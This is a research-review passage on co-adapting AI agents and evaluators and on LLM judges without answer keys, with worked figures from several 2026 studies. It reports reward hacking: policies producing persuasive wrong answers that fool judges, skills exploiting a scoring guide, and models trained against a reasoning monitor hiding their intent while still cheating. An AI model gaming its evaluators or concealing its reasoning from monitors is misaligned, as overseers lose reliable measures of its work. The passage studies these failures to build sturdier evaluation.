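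*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to estimate how much an outside anchor helps. An agent and its evaluator both revise their instructions while working on a single task, and the evaluator can use tools to inspect the results. In one budget spreadsheet, the evaluator first checked only the labels and headers. A revised version also read the cells, so it could check the totals. The table gives the share of tasks completed on two benchmarks, one of office workflows and one of banking requests.

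| Version | Workflows | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Only the agent's instructions change | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Both sets of instructions change | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| A different search method, using the benchmark's scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 and 2.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs. The search method in the last row reached only 31.8% and 41.2% without the benchmark's scores, so using the scores added about 11 and 15 points. Outside feedback is unlikely to help that much in practice, because this method could use the same scores that later measured its success. Even so, correct feedback helped much more than revising the evaluator without it.

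### Self-play against a judge without an answer key

Some methods use no outside labels. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, has several agents criticize one another's solutions and rewards a criticism when it leads to a better solution. It reports consistent gains over models that simply reward themselves. It also warns that if a grader scores longer answers above better ones, training will build that bias into the policy.

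Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how badly this can fail on grade-school math problems. A language model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Zhou also checked the answers against known solutions but did not use the results in training.

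In one run with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate (the share of answers that the judge accepted) rose from 0.65 to 0.81 while accuracy stayed near 0.24. This happened in three of five runs, and in the other two the pass rate didn't rise. The effect was larger with Qwen3-4B, whose pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

The pass rate depends on how often the judge accepts each kind of answer:

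pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before training, the Qwen3 judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Since 21% of the answers were correct, the average score was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.72. After training, in one of the three runs, the judge accepted 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones. This raised the average score by about 0.2, although the model solved no more problems than before.

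The later wrong answers were more convincing, so the judge's acceptance of them was not only due to it becoming more lenient. When Zhou used the original model to judge both sets of answers, it also accepted many more of the later wrong ones. Other judges accepted more wrong answers too, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen3 model. Requiring three judges from different families to agree didn't solve the problem. When Zhou used their unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

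When Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, apparently because seeing the proposed answer influenced its calculation. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.

This removes the gap because a persuasive explanation no longer helps. The judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own solution, which the policy can't alter, so a wrong answer passes only when the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge solved 93% of these problems, which limits the share of wrong answers it accepts to about 7%. The actual share is lower because two wrong answers rarely match.

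Zhou repeated three of the Gemma runs with a Qwen3 model that solved each problem without seeing Gemma's answer. In the run described above, the pass rate fell from 0.25 to 0.21 and accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.21. The reward still tracked accuracy, but the policy didn't get better at math.

Zhou also gave the judge an unusual advantage by letting it work through the problem while making the Qwen3 policy answer without reasoning, which kept the policy's accuracy near 20%. When the policy could reason too, its accuracy started at about 84%, and the gap after training was only about 0.09. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with test results. Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters but widened it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, which usually got its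 own solution wrong. The method also needs a final answer to compare, which an essay doesn't have.

### An anchor of ten examples

Even a small anchor can help. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Double Ratchet, which develops a metric together with an agent's skills (procedures that the agent saves and reuses). The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. The search favors combinations that agree with ten reference examples, and the result is tested on separate examples that aren't used in the search.

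Ten examples aren't enough to identify a good metric. A metric that is right 80% of the time will score all ten correctly about 11% of the time, so a search through 100 such metrics should find about 11 that look perfect. The separate test is meant to catch metrics that were just lucky.

With these safeguards, the skills achieved 88–110% of the improvement that the same method produced with correct answers or the best available scoring guide, across programming, database queries and report writing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its anchor, the metric became a "vacuous detector". For example, a detector that never reports a defect would never give conflicting verdicts and would pass every new skill. Samuel gave his checkers program a fixed weight for piece advantage to prevent the same kind of collapse.

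The safeguards didn't stop every kind of exploitation. In report writing, the skills came to exploit the scoring guide. Co-training fixed the problem with one added detector, but only after an independent judge outside the training loop had found it. Excluding ties, a judge with information about the task then rated the new reports above the original ones in 77% of pairs.

### Repairing blind spots or sharing them

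In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite two studies to support their view that co-adaptation often ends in shared blind spots. The results from Wolf and colleagues mostly suggest the opposite, since over-optimization shrank as the reward model learned from newer answers. Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read models' written reasoning and catch them cheating on programming tasks. Models trained against the monitor learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. This shows that a policy can adapt to its evaluator, but not that retraining the evaluator would have failed.

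Both readings can be right, but about different errors. Suppose people label the policy's answers after each round, and there are two ways to get an undeserved high score, only one of which people recognize.

| Answer | True quality | Score before relabeling | Score after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Obvious trick | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Subtle trick | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

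The policy first learns the obvious trick. Co-training adds labels that correct the reward model's score for that trick, which steers the policy toward the subtle one. More labels of the same kind won't help there, because the labelers share the reward model's blind spot. Real labelers may well have such blind spots. Zhou cites work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

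Accurate labels aren't always enough to prevent exploits. In KataGo's defensive training, the rules of Go determined the result of each game, yet new ring attacks still beat KataGo. Training on a wider range of attacks might fix that kind of failure, but correcting wrong labels requires a different source of labels.

A separate test, such as Zhou's known solutions, can reveal either problem, as it can for a fixed evaluator. But each time developers use the test to choose between versions, they favor versions that happen to do well on it, so the test becomes a weaker check on later versions.
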